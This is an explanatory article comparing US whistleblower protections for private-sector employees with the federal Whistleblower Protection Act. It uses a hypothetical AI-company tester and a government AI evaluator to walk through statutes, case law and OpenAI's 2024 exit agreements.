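# Whistleblower protection for private-sector employees in the United States, and how it falls short of the federal Whistleblower Protection Act

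## How US law treats private employees who report wrongdoing

Whistleblower protection laws forbid employers to punish whistleblowers, people (most often employees) who report suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. The main such law for federal employees, the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 (WPA), protects most civilian staff who report lawbreaking, gross waste or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", even where the danger breaks no law. Congress has passed no equivalent law for employees of private companies. They rely on dozens of federal statutes, most of them written for one industry or one kind of offense, on state statutes that differ widely, and on claims that judges have developed case by case. No federal whistleblower statute is written specifically for employees of AI companies.

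### At-will employment and what a statute changes

Private employment in the US is at-will by default. An employee without a fixed-term contract can quit at any time, and the employer can fire them at any time for "good cause, bad cause, or no cause at all" (Muhl, 2001, *The employment-at-will doctrine*). *Filling in the Gap* (Ali, 2026) reports that forty-nine states follow this rule; Montana dropped it by statute in 1987. Some workers are exempt because their union contract allows dismissal only for just cause, but union membership fell to a record low in 2024.

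By default, an engineer who is fired for telling a manager that a product is dangerous has no legal claim, even if the engineer was right. An anti-retaliation statute prohibits the company from firing the engineer for making the report. The company may still dismiss the engineer for poor work, in a reorganization, or for no reason at all, so most disputes are about the employer's motive.

Statutes of this kind vary a great deal. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, which advises the House of Representatives on whistleblowing, sets out the main differences between the federal ones, and they reduce to five questions that one can put to any whistleblower law:

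1. Who is covered? Some laws stop at current and former employees, while others take in contractors, applicants or interns.
2. What may the person report? Usually it is a listed kind of misconduct, and usually a breach of law.
3. To whom? A report to a regulator may count where the same report to a journalist does not.
4. How does the person prove retaliation?
5. What is the remedy, and how soon must the person ask for it? The time limits alone run from 30 days to three years.

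In a hypothetical case, a tester at a privately held AI company and an evaluator at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests AI models for the federal government, both find that the company's new model gives substantial help to someone planning a mass-casualty attack. The company releases the model anyway and, as far as anyone knows, breaks no law by doing so. The tester and the evaluator each report the danger to a federal agency, and six weeks later both have lost their jobs. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* uses a similar case, in which a company deploys a model its own testers have found useful for making bioweapons, to argue that protection should not depend on whether a law was broken.

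The WPA protects federal employees, not private-sector ones. The First Amendment's guarantee of free speech restrains only the government, a limit that lawyers call the state action doctrine, so private-sector employees have no constitutional protection against the way their employer regulates or reacts to their speech (Kaufman 2019). When a dismissed employee named McVey tried to bring a free-speech claim against a private employer in New Jersey, the appeals court looked at similar cases in other states and concluded that no such liability exists, according to the law firm Cozen O'Connor's *#No Filter*. The Economic Policy Institute's *Was it something I said?* even describes companies arguing that laws protecting workers' speech violate the companies' own First Amendment rights.

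The evaluator does have a constitutional claim, but it is weaker than it sounds. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds notes that public employees must usually be speaking as private citizens to be protected, and that a court may still rule against them unless the public's interest in the information outweighs the government's interest in restricting it. A test result that an evaluator writes up as part of the job may not count as private speech. Even federal staff therefore get most of their practical protection from statute.

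### One industry at a time

Congress first addressed the reporting of wrongdoing within government. In 1778, after two naval officers suffered retaliation for reporting their commander's mistreatment of prisoners, it resolved that everyone in the service of the United States had a duty to report misconduct. Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863 after rampant fraud by suppliers to the Union Army. Dinoso and Jencka, in *An Overview of Whistleblower Protections*, trace this pattern of scandal followed by legislation into modern finance, where the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 followed the collapse of the energy trader Enron and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 followed the 2008 financial crisis.

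Other industries got their laws in between. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, lists nuclear energy in 1978 and airlines in 2000. Food followed in 2011, after a run of deadly contamination outbreaks. Congress tended to act after disasters, though it passed the nuclear provision some months before the accident at Three Mile Island. More consistently, it took up each industry separately and wrote each law afresh.

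Nobody has a definitive list of federal whistleblower protection statutes. The Congressional Research Service put together its *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* (2026) by searching the federal code for words such as "discharge" and "retaliate", and it warns that it may have missed some. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department's workplace-safety agency, handles retaliation complaints under 25 of these statutes. OSHA's *Whistleblower Statutes Summary Chart* (2024) sorts them into environmental, transportation, financial, consumer and insurance laws, and lists one as "multi" sector. None is specifically for software, AI or technology companies.

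The terms differ even between neighbors on the chart. Sixteen of the 25 ask the employee to show only that the report was a contributing factor, meaning that it played some part in the employer's decision. Three demand "but for" causation, which means the employer would not have acted had there been no report. Fifteen have a kick-out provision, which lets the employee take the case to a federal court if the Labor Department has not decided it within a set time. Five of the laws, on the chart's figures:

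| Law | Reports it protects | Days to complain | Kick-out to federal court | Link to be shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Reorganization Act | Violations of nuclear law | 180 | After 365 days | Contributing factor |
| AIR21 (aviation) | Violations of air safety law | 90 | None | Contributing factor |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Securities and related fraud | 180 | After 180 days | Contributing factor |
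| Food Safety Modernization Act | Violations of food and drug law | 180 | After 210 days | Contributing factor |
| Section 11(c), Occupational Safety and Health Act | Workplace safety and health | 30 | None | But for |

The table has no row for AI, which advocates of a new law mostly attribute to timing. The National Law Review's *An AI Whistleblower Bill is Urgently Needed* (2025) notes that the public hardly noticed the industry before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, that legislation lags behind the technology, and that executives have pressed Congress for "light touch" rules.

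Timing can't be the whole explanation, because the rest of the technology industry is decades old and has no statute either. The Signals Network's *Big Tech Accountability Depends on Better Protection for Whistleblowers* (2024) describes it as an unregulated industry whose biggest revelations of the past decade came from its own employees. The lack of regulation is probably the better explanation. Most of the statutes on OSHA's chart protect employees who report violations of existing rules. For example, an aircraft mechanic might report a breach of a Federal Aviation Administration standard, and a cannery worker a breach of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Congress has written no comparable code for AI, so a whistleblower law of this kind would give employees few violations to report. However, the railroad and public transit statutes also protect employees who report hazardous safety or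 security conditions, and they could be a model for an industry with few rules.

### Two federal rules that reach nearly every employer

Section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, the "multi" sector law on the chart, applies to private employers generally. The wording in OSHA's *Occupational Safety and Health Act (OSH Act), Section 11(c)* forbids anyone to fire or otherwise discriminate against an employee for filing a complaint "under or related to this Act", testifying in a proceeding under it, or exercising a right it confers. In practice, this protects employees who complain to OSHA, another agency or management about safety and health at work, such as a technician who reports a faulty fume hood. The tester's report is about what strangers might do with a released model, and it is hard to see how that counts as a complaint about safety on the company's own premises.

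An employee whose report does concern a covered subject has little time to file and little control over the case. The employee must complain to the Secretary of Labor within 30 days of the retaliation. Officials ordinarily presume that a later complaint is untimely, but the regulation allows exceptions, for instance when the employer hid or misrepresented its grounds for the dismissal (Government Publishing Office, 2019). The Labor Department then investigates, and the statute calls for it to answer within 90 days. If the Secretary finds a violation, the Secretary sues the employer in federal court, where a judge can order reinstatement and back pay.

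If the investigators dismiss the complaint, the employee has 15 days to ask OSHA to review its own decision. The employee cannot get a hearing before an administrative law judge, which 22 of the other statutes on the chart allow. The statute also has no kick-out provision, which would let the employee take the case to federal court if the agency took too long to decide, and it gives the employee no right to sue on their own. A good claim can therefore fail because an agency with a heavy caseload did not pursue it.

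The second rule, 18 U.S.C. 1513(e), is a criminal law that applies in every industry. As it appears in Justia's *2023 U.S. Code* (2023), it prohibits knowingly harming a person, "with the intent to retaliate", for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about the commission or possible commission of a federal offense. The harm expressly includes interference with the person's job or livelihood, and the maximum prison term is ten years.

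That penalty is severe, but it does little for most dismissed employees. Federal prosecutors decide whether to charge anyone, and they would have to prove retaliatory intent beyond a reasonable doubt. A conviction would not in itself give the employee their job back. The subsection also covers only information about federal offenses that is given to law enforcement. The tester's result shows that the model would help a customer who was planning an attack, but releasing a model with that capability is no known offense. The subsection might apply if the tester had found records of a real customer planning a real attack and taken them to the FBI.

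### Dismissal against public policy

Where no statute helps, a dismissed employee can try suing for wrongful discharge in violation of public policy, a claim that judges created. It began in California in 1959 with the case of Peter Petermann, a business agent for the Teamsters union. The union told him to lie to a committee of the state legislature, and fired him the day after he answered truthfully. The court reasoned that because perjury is a crime, letting employers fire people for refusing to commit it would undermine state policy. Other states were slow to follow, but Muhl counted 43 states that recognized some form of the claim by October 2000.

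The weak point of a wrongful discharge claim is the phrase "public policy", which courts have read differently. The Illinois Supreme Court read it broadly in 1981, when Ray Palmateer alleged that International Harvester had fired him for telling the police about a coworker's possible crimes. No Illinois law required or specifically permitted such a report, but the court found that public policy favored citizens who expose crime. It also rejected the old defense of at-will employment, that employers can fire as freely as employees can quit, because workers with specialized skills cannot easily find another job that uses them. Two years later the Wisconsin Supreme Court limited the claim to policies already present in a constitution or statute. The court said it was not enough for an employee's conduct to be "praiseworthy" or to have done the public some good.

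Some states reject the claim or limit it narrowly. Georgia does not recognize it. Ali notes that Texas allows it only for employees who refused to commit an unlawful act. New York's highest court declined to create it, holding that a change of this size was for the legislature to make.

States that accept the public-policy exception to at-will employment use two main tests. Most require a well-defined public policy and a case that fits one of four categories: refusing to break the law, performing an important public obligation, exercising a statutory right, or whistleblowing. A few, including Ohio, Washington and West Virginia, use a more flexible test that Henry Perritt formulated in 1991. The employee must identify a clear public policy, show that discouraging conduct like theirs would jeopardize it, and show that the conduct led to the dismissal. The claim succeeds only if the employer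 also lacked an overriding justification.

Results are hard to predict even when courts apply the same test, as two of Ali's cases show. Todd Jarrell, a cable technician in West Virginia, reported that coworkers were sabotaging the company's lines to earn overtime repairing them. Such sabotage is a crime in the state, and Jarrell alleged that somebody had died in a medical emergency while the lines were down. The company fired him within a year. In 2023 the state's highest court ruled for the company, reasoning that the criminal statute protected property and did not put employers on notice of any substantial public policy. In Ohio, Barbara Blackburn and Heather Esposito told their employer that a dentist was coming to work hungover and injuring patients. Their claim under the state whistleblower statute failed because the court found no crime in what they had reported, but their public-policy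 claim survived summary judgment, the stage at which a judge can end a case without a trial.

The man who reported a crime lost, but the women could go on with their case even though they had reported no crime. A lawyer advising either side beforehand might well have predicted the opposite outcomes. The Institute for Law & AI says that whistleblowers struggle to tell in advance, even with legal advice, whether the common law will protect them. This uncertainty matters more here than in most areas of law because employees have to decide whether to speak before any court has looked at the facts.

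The tester's best precedents come from Washington State. In 1996 its supreme court sided with Gardner, an armored-truck driver whose employer had fired him for breaking a strict and sensible company rule by leaving his truck to rescue a woman from a man with a knife. No statute covered the situation, but the judges found a public policy of protecting human life in the law of self-defense and the emergency exceptions to the rules on police searches. In 2008 the same court relied on that policy in the case of an employee who had needed time off to escape domestic violence, although no one faced imminent death. A tester who warns of a mass-casualty attack could argue from both decisions. The company would reply, much as Jarrell's employer did, that it had no legal notice that releasing the model was against public policy, and the absence of AI rules strengthens that reply.

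Ali would like courts everywhere to build on the Washington cases and treat public health and safety as a clear public policy in every whistleblower's claim. Ali's proposed test would no longer require the reported conduct to be illegal, a requirement that defeats most claims like the tester's. But it would protect only concerns that the employee had raised with a supervisor, and the tester reported the concern to a federal agency.

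## What the Whistleblower Protection Act gives federal employees

The evaluator at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation made the same report as the tester and lost their job just as quickly, but has a much stronger claim because the WPA protects reports of dangers even when no law has been broken. Congress has since extended the Act's wording to employees of federal contractors, and the AI whistleblower bill uses the same wording.

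Federal employees had some protection before the WPA. The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 barred retaliation against whistleblowers and created the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates and prosecutes retaliation, and the Merit Systems Protection Board, which decides cases. The Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024) quotes Senator Carl Levin on two surveys of federal employees, in which the share who kept quiet about wrongdoing for fear of reprisal still rose from 20 percent in 1980 to 37 percent in 1983. Congress passed the WPA in 1989 and strengthened it in 2012.

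### What an employee may report

The core of the Act is one paragraph of the federal code, 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(8). It forbids officials with power over personnel decisions to punish an employee, or threaten to, because of a disclosure that the employee reasonably believes to be evidence of any of five things. The Congressional Research Service collects the readings that the Board and the courts have given to each:

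| What the employee reports | How the Board and the courts read it |
|---|---|
| Violation of a law, rule or regulation | Can lie in the future if it is "real and immediate"; trivial slips do not count |
| Gross mismanagement | Creates a substantial risk of serious harm to the agency's ability to do its work |
| Gross waste of funds | Spending far out of proportion to the likely benefit, beyond what people could debate |
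| Abuse of authority | Arbitrary use of power that harms someone's rights or benefits the official or the official's favorites |
| Substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Depends on how likely the harm is, when it might come and how bad it would be |

An employee's belief is reasonable, even if mistaken, when a disinterested observer who knew what the employee knew or could easily have found out could reasonably reach the same conclusion. An evaluator who misread a test result would still be protected if a competent colleague might have read the data the same way. A hunch without supporting data would not be enough.

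Ordinary disagreement with policy does not qualify. Title 5 of the U.S. Code excludes communications about lawful, discretionary policy decisions from its definition of "disclosure", unless the employee reasonably believes that they reveal one of the five listed problems. That line is hard to draw when the danger comes from a policy. In 2003 Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, told the *Washington Post* that her force had too few officers. The Board at first treated the interview as a policy disagreement "over which reasonable minds might differ", according to the Federal Circuit's 2008 decision in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior*. The court, which hears most appeals from the Board, found that the Board had confused gross mismanagement with danger to the public. Whether reasonable people could defend a policy bears on a claim of gross mismanagement, but even a defensible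 policy can endanger the public. The court later accepted that the Act covered what Chambers had told the newspaper.

The Federal Circuit ties the likelihood and timing of the harm to the word "specific", and its gravity to the word "substantial". The evaluator could easily show that the danger is substantial, since the harm is a mass-casualty attack. Showing that it is specific would be harder, because nobody can name the attacker or the date, and the agency would argue that a model that might someday help an attacker is a speculative risk. The evaluator's best answer is that the company has already released the model and that the test data show how much help it gives.

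The danger also came from a company, not the government. In such cases the Board asks whether the government's own interests or reputation are at stake, and an evaluator whose office had tested the model could probably show that they are. If the Center had suppressed the findings, the evaluator could also argue that the Act protects disclosing the suppression. Since 2012 it has protected disclosures about attempts to distort or suppress research, analysis or technical information to the same extent as other disclosures.

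### Whom the employee may tell

An employee can make a protected disclosure to anyone, including a journalist, unless release of the information is "specifically prohibited by law" or an executive order requires the information to stay secret for reasons of national defense or foreign affairs.

The Supreme Court read the first exception narrowly in 2015, in the case of Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal who had told the press about a plan to cut costs by suspending air marshals' travel. An agency regulation barred the release of such information. The Court held that "law" in the exception means a statute, so an agency cannot remove its employees' protection by writing a regulation. The Congressional Research Service explains that even a statute counts only if it is specific enough to leave the agency no discretion.

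This matters to an AI evaluator, who handles information that companies regard as confidential. A criminal statute, the Trade Secrets Act, restricts what federal employees may reveal about private businesses, and the agency would say it rules out a press interview about how a model works. The evaluator would be safer going to the Special Counsel or to the agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, because reports to them are protected even when the information is classified or a statute forbids its release. The Whistleblower Protection Act also protects reports to Congress if the information is unclassified, and in some cases if it is classified.

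Going to the Special Counsel can also oblige the government to respond, and the tester has no comparable procedure. The Special Counsel has 45 days to decide whether there is a substantial likelihood that the employee's report reveals one of the five problems. If there is, the head of the agency must investigate and send back a signed report, normally within 60 days, which the Special Counsel forwards to the President and the relevant committees of Congress. The Special Counsel may not name the employee without consent unless that is necessary to avert an imminent danger or crime.

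The next paragraph of the code, 2302(b)(9), protects conduct related to disclosures. The Merit Systems Protection Board's *Initial Decision* (2022), a ruling by one of its administrative judges, lists the main examples, including helping a colleague with a complaint, cooperating with an inspector general, and refusing an order that would require the employee to violate a law, rule or regulation. The protection for refusing orders is narrow. An evaluator could refuse to falsify a record that a statute requires to be accurate, but one who refused to sign off on a dangerous but lawful release would have to rely on (b)(8) and would need to have told somebody about the danger.

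### Proving retaliation

The employee has to prove that they made a protected disclosure, that an official took or threatened a personnel action, and that the disclosure was a contributing factor in that action. The standard of proof is a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that each element is more likely than not.

The term "personnel action" covers dismissals, transfers, pay decisions, performance reviews, orders to undergo psychiatric testing and the enforcement of non-disclosure agreements. Courts have held that it does not cover the loss of a security clearance. According to the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, employees can challenge the suspension of a clearance only if it lasts at least a year, and a retaliatory investigation only if it leads to something like a dismissal. An evaluator who tests whether models help with weapons may well need a clearance. An agency could suspend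 that clearance and stop the evaluator's work for months without taking any action the Board can review.

A contributing factor is one that tends to affect the decision in any way, alone or together with other factors. Before 1989, employees had to show that their whistleblowing was a "significant" or even "predominant" factor, a burden Congress came to see as excessive. They can now meet their burden without direct evidence of what the manager was thinking. Under the knowledge/timing test, which the Merit Systems Protection Board describes as the most common method of proof, employees need only show that the official knew of the disclosure and acted soon enough afterward for a reasonable person to connect the two.

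An action can come many months after a disclosure and still count as soon enough. In the Merit Systems Protection Board case *Salazar v. Department of Veterans Affairs* (2022), Anthony Salazar supervised drivers for a veterans' healthcare system in Los Angeles. In October 2013 he reported that a program had left vehicle keys and fuel cards unsecured and that vehicles were missing. The Board accepted the link between his report and a series of actions that began seven months later and ended with his removal after sixteen months. The evaluator's six weeks would easily qualify, provided that whoever ordered the dismissal knew about the report.

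The burden then moves to the agency, which must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the disclosure. This standard is higher than the employee's, since the evidence must leave the judge with a "firm belief" that the agency's claim is true. The Board weighs the strength of the agency's reasons, the officials' motive to retaliate, and the agency's treatment of similar employees who are not whistleblowers. Suppose the Center claims that it cut the evaluator's post to save money. Budget papers from before the report would help its case, as would evidence that other evaluators lost their jobs at the same time. If it drew up the plan a week after the report and cut only one post, it would probably lose.

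Agencies sometimes fail at this stage. The Merit Systems Protection Board's *Case Report December 16 2022* (2022) summarizes the case of an employee whose agency removed him after he gave information to an inspector general. The agency's knowledge that he had done so and the timing of his removal established a link between the two, and the agency could not show that it would have removed him anyway.

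The Sarbanes-Oxley Act borrowed this two-part framework for private employees, but it is less certain that the same generous definition of a contributing factor covers them. SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* records that on November 24, 2025, the Supreme Court declined to decide whether the "in any way" definition applies to them.

### From the Special Counsel to the courts

One federal court has called the WPA's procedure an "obstacle course". For most kinds of retaliation, the employee must first complain to the Special Counsel. The employee has three years to do so, compared with 30 days under section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act. The Special Counsel then has 240 days to decide whether there are reasonable grounds to believe that retaliation occurred, and can ask the Board to suspend the personnel action in the meantime. If it finds such grounds and the agency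 does not correct the retaliation within a reasonable time, the Special Counsel can ask the Board to order a remedy and to discipline the officials responsible.

Once the Special Counsel closes an employee's case, or 120 days have passed, the employee can take it to the Board without the Special Counsel, through what the statute calls an individual right of action. Section 11(c) gives no such right. To get a hearing before an administrative judge, the employee must make a "nonfrivolous" allegation, meaning a plausible one that would support the claim if true. The losing side can ask the Board's members to review the judge's ruling, and the employee can appeal the final decision to a federal appeals court.

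An employee can usually take a shorter route by appealing a dismissal directly to the Board and raising retaliation as a defense, without going to the Special Counsel. Probationary employees generally lack this option, so whether the evaluator could use it may depend on how long the evaluator had been in the job. An employee who wins can get the job back, with back pay, attorney's fees, medical costs and compensatory damages.

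### The 2012 repairs and the people still left out

Between 1989 and 2012, the Board and the Federal Circuit interpreted the Act increasingly narrowly. In *Willis* (1998), the court denied protection to a government inspector because his reports were part of his regular duties. It held in 2000 that repeating information others already knew was not a disclosure, and in *Huffman* (2001) that telling a wrongdoer about the wrongdoing was not one either. Each ruling has some logic as a reading of the word "disclosure", but together they excluded much of what a conscientious employee does first, which is to do the job properly and report problems to a supervisor.

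The Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012 overrode all three. An employee now keeps protection regardless of motive, and even if the report went to the supervisor responsible for the problem, repeated known facts, was not in writing, or came long after the events. The same law bars agencies from enforcing non-disclosure agreements that lack a statement preserving whistleblower rights. It also let employees appeal to federal courts of appeals other than the Federal Circuit, at first temporarily. The evaluator's spoken warning to the manager who approved the model's release can therefore be protected as fully as a letter to Congress.

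The Act does not cover many people who work for the government, including employees of the courts, the Postal Service and most of the legislative branch, uniformed members of the military, and employees of contractors. It also excludes the FBI, the CIA, the National Security Agency and several other intelligence agencies, although some of their staff have separate protections.

The WPA also excludes positions of a "policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character". This exclusion has become more important since January 2025, when President Trump ordered the creation of Schedule Policy/Career, a category for career staff in policy-related positions that removes most of their civil-service protections. According to the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, employees whom an agency places in this category also lose the WPA's protections. Testing AI models seems unlikely to count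 as making policy, but advising the Commerce Department on what the results mean for a model's release might, and a small office may well expect the same person to do both.

### When reporting is the job

The Act is weakest for employees like the evaluator, whose job is to find dangers. When Congress overrode *Willis*, it still gave duty speech, meaning reports made in the normal course of a job, less protection than other disclosures. An employee who makes such a report must also show that the agency acted "in reprisal" for it, which the Senate committee described as a "slightly higher burden".

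The committee had auditors in mind because, as the Merit Systems Protection Board explains in *Salazar*, an agency normally judges them by their record of finding wrongdoing. Managers could hardly supervise auditors if no personnel decision could take that record into account. But the committee also wanted to protect an auditor who suffers for refusing to water down a report. In 2017 Congress limited the higher burden to employees whose "principal job function" is to regularly investigate and disclose wrongdoing. Salazar's main job was running a vehicle fleet, so the Board applied the ordinary rules to him.

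The Merit Systems Protection Board's *Williams v. Department of Defense* (2023) is closer to the evaluator's situation. Nikesha Williams worked for the Defense Contract Management Agency at a Raytheon plant in Massachusetts, where she inspected the defense contractor's quality systems. The agency fired her during her probationary period, and she alleged that it was because she had reported defects. The Board told the judge to determine whether investigating and disclosing wrongdoing was her primary job, and whether she had made the reports in the normal course of her duties. The ordinary rules would apply unless both were true, in which case she would have to prove that the agency had an improper, retaliatory motive.

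The Board listed five kinds of circumstantial evidence that can help show motive: knowledge and timing, the strength of the agency's reasons, whether the reports were aimed at the officials personally, any desire those officials had to retaliate, and the treatment of comparable employees. An agency normally has to address three of these under the clear and convincing standard. In duty speech cases, the employee must win on them first, and if the agency's motives remain unclear, the agency does not have to prove anything.

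Kim Farrington was a cabin-safety inspector at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In March 2003, an AirTran jet made an emergency landing at LaGuardia Airport, and the flight attendants struggled to deploy the slide at the tail exit. Farrington told FAA management and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, about failures in the airline's training. Her lawyer, Guyer (2025), says in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that AirTran had trained its crews on a mockup of a different aircraft. According to Guyer, the airline asked the FAA to remove Farrington from overseeing it, managers then stopped her from dealing with the airline directly, and in 2004 the FAA proposed to remove her from federal service.

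The Board ruled in March 2023 that everything she had reported was duty speech. It relied partly on her job description, which mentioned taking part in accident investigations, and partly on office customs such as a senior manager's open-door policy. Because she had not proved a retaliatory motive, the Board did not decide whether the FAA could justify its actions by clear and convincing evidence. The Federal Circuit affirmed in February 2025 without giving reasons.

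Senators Charles Grassley and Ron Wyden, joined by three advocacy groups, urged the Supreme Court to take the case. In *Brief of Amici Curiae Senators Charles Grassley and Ron Wyden*, their lawyer, Renner (2025), argued that the Board had relied on a job description without finding that investigating wrongdoing was Farrington's principal function. Renner also argued that requiring an employee to prove retaliation at the outset decides the whole case at that stage, so the agency's burden of proof never affects the outcome.

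Renner seems right about the effect, but the history is less one-sided than the brief suggests. The 2012 Senate report uses the very words of the motive requirement, so the Board did not invent it. But the committee called the extra burden slight, and a slight burden on the employee should not cancel a heavy one on the agency. The Supreme Court did not resolve the matter because, according to the Fed Circuit Blog's *Farrington v. Department of Transportation*, it refused on November 24, 2025, to hear the case.

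Grassley then introduced a bill in March 2026, with Wyden as cosponsor, that would require duty speech to meet only the contributing-factor test. Tom Devine of the Government Accountability Project, which supports the bill, says in *Grassley Introduces Bipartisan Legislation Expanding Whistleblower Protections* (Office of Senator Chuck Grassley) that no other US whistleblower law gives duty speech second-class rights.

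Without such a change, the evaluator's case could depend on the word "wrongdoing". Measuring what a model can do is arguably not an investigation of wrongdoing, since no rule forbids the release of a dangerous model. If so, the ordinary test applies. The agency would reply that the evaluator's whole job is to find and report dangers, much as Farrington's was. Reporting to a different agency would not be enough to resolve this, because the Board counted Farrington's reports to the accident investigators as part of her normal duties. The evaluator would have a stronger case if staff at the Center did not usually deal with the agency that received the report.

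### The record in practice

The longest delays tend to come after the Special Counsel has finished. Williams lost her job in October 2016, and the Special Counsel closed her case about a year later. A judge dismissed her claim without a hearing in February 2018, and the Board didn't send it back for one until August 2023. Salazar waited almost eight years after his removal for a Board decision, which also sent his case back. Farrington went to the Board in 2009, had a two-day hearing in 2013 and got a final ruling in 2023. By then the recording of the hearing was almost inaudible and the court reporter had died.

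This is partly because the Board had no quorum from January 2017 to March 2022, so its members could not rule on petitions for review. These are also contested cases that reached the Board's members, and a typical complaint ends sooner. A 2008 Board report cited by the Congressional Research Service found that the Special Counsel typically gets employees a remedy by negotiating with the agency. A count of Board rulings therefore misses many of the people the Act helps.

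Dinoso and Jencka cite Federal News Network reports that whistleblower complaints to the Office of Special Counsel fell by nearly half over the five years to early 2024, and that by January 2025 the office had a record caseload and growing concerns about staffing. Both can be true because the office also handles many complaints that don't involve whistleblowing.

Fewer complaints doesn't necessarily mean less retaliation, since employees may be too frightened to complain. A guide in the National Law Review cites a Board survey about events in 2010. About a third of the people who thought they had been identified as the source of a report said they had experienced threats or reprisals. Those events predate the 2012 amendments, so the survey is poor evidence of how well the current law works.

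The independence of both bodies is now a more serious concern. Congress meant them to be independent of the President, whose appointees run the agencies they police, and allowed their leaders to be removed only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In February 2025 President Trump dismissed the Special Counsel, Hampton Dellinger, without citing any of these grounds. Dellinger sued, but dropped the case in March after an appeals court let the dismissal take effect.

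Trump also removed Cathy Harris, one of the Board members who had decided the Salazar, Williams and Farrington cases. In *Trump v. Wilcox* (2025), the Supreme Court allowed the removal to stand while Harris challenged it. The Court declined to review the removal on June 30, 2026, as reported in Mealey's *U.S. High Court Denies Petition By MSPB Member Seeking Removal Review* (2026). The Board lost its quorum again for several months in 2025 but was working by the new year. A Board case report, reproduced on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, lists a precedential decision of January 22, 2026.

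Guyer argues that a President who dislikes whistleblower claims can now remind Board members that they could lose their jobs. This is an advocate's warning, and it does not show that any member has given in to pressure. Still, an evaluator whose report embarrassed the administration over its AI policy would have to seek help from officials the President can dismiss.

Federal employees also cannot easily bypass these officials. In *Margolin v. National Association of Immigration Judges* (2026), the Supreme Court reversed a ruling that had let the association challenge in federal court a policy restricting what immigration judges may say in public about their work. The association had argued that employees should not first have to go through a cumbersome administrative process, according to the Knight Institute's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Challenge to Federal Policy Silencing Immigration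 Judges* (2026). The case was not about retaliation under the WPA, but it shows how firmly the Court holds federal employees to the administrative route.

Some private employees have better options than federal employees do. The kick-out provision in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act lets them take their case to federal court, whereas the WPA's 120-day rule lets federal employees go only to the Board. The WPA gives no general right to a jury trial and no financial award beyond compensation for the employee's losses. Dinoso and Jencka note that successful whistleblowers under some other federal programs receive between 10 and 30 percent of the money the government recovers. The tester has none of these advantages, because those laws don't cover reports of a danger that is lawful.

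## OpenAI's exit agreements of 2024

The tester in the hypothetical case has little legal protection, and a contract with the employer can reduce it further. A non-disclosure agreement forbids revealing confidential information, and a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticizing the company, even based on public facts. Until May 2024, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gave departing employees papers that contained both and told them they would keep equity they had already earned only if they signed.

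### What departing employees had to sign

The terms became public on May 17, 2024, when *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) described an agreement that barred former employees from criticizing OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the terms could lose all their vested equity.

Employees at OpenAI, as at many startups, often receive most of their pay as equity. The equity vests, or becomes theirs, on a schedule in their contract, and they tend to think of vested equity like salary they have already been paid. OpenAI was worth about $80 billion at the time, so a former employee's stake could be worth millions of dollars.

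Piper's second Vox article, on May 22, reproduced some of the documents. OpenAI's separation letter told employees that they had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep their vested units. The incorporation documents of the holding company that handled the equity contained the same rule. They also gave the company "sole and absolute discretion" to reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero, and let it decide who could take part in tender offers. These are occasional sales that a private company organizes, and staff may have no other way to sell their equity.

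OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign quickly. In two cases Vox reviewed, it gave them seven days to sign and resisted requests for more time to consult a lawyer. One former employee got legal advice anyway and turned down the first version. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead told him he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. If he refused, he would keep the equity but might never be able to sell it.

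Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, refused to sign the exit agreement. He had quit because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence, AI that can do anything a human can. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. OpenAI maintains that it never took away anyone's vested equity, whether or not they signed, so by its account he lost nothing, though he had no way of knowing that when he refused.

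Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized the day after the first article and wrote that he hadn't known about the provision but should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that it dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. But Kwon had signed the separation letter, and Altman had signed the incorporation documents in April 2023. The signatures make it hard to blame the terms on someone junior, though they don't prove that either man knew about the provision, since executives sometimes sign papers they haven't read closely.

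OpenAI then promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It also released former employees from existing non-disparagement obligations unless the obligation was mutual. It was vaguer about tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company didn't expect this to change.

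### Why doubtful terms still kept people quiet

OpenAI might well have lost in court if it had tried to enforce the harshest terms. The Institute for Law & AI notes that courts sometimes refuse, on public-policy grounds, to enforce non-disclosure agreements against legitimate whistleblowers. A former employee who had reported a crime to the police would have had the best chance of avoiding enforcement. The non-disparagement clause was also weak under contract law, which generally requires each side to give the other something new, because OpenAI was offering people equity they had already earned. The company could have replied that its documents had always made the equity conditional, and no court seems to have decided the point.

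A court would probably have upheld other terms, such as a promise not to tell competitors how OpenAI trains its models. A former employee who told a newspaper about a dangerous but lawful model release would have faced much the same uncertainty as the employees in the wrongful-discharge cases.

Few departing employees could test the terms, because doing so meant refusing to sign, risking what might be most of their wealth, and then paying for a lawsuit against a far richer opponent. OpenAI already controlled the equity, so it did not have to sue. Most people gave in, according to Vox, and the secrecy clause then stopped them from warning colleagues who had not yet left.

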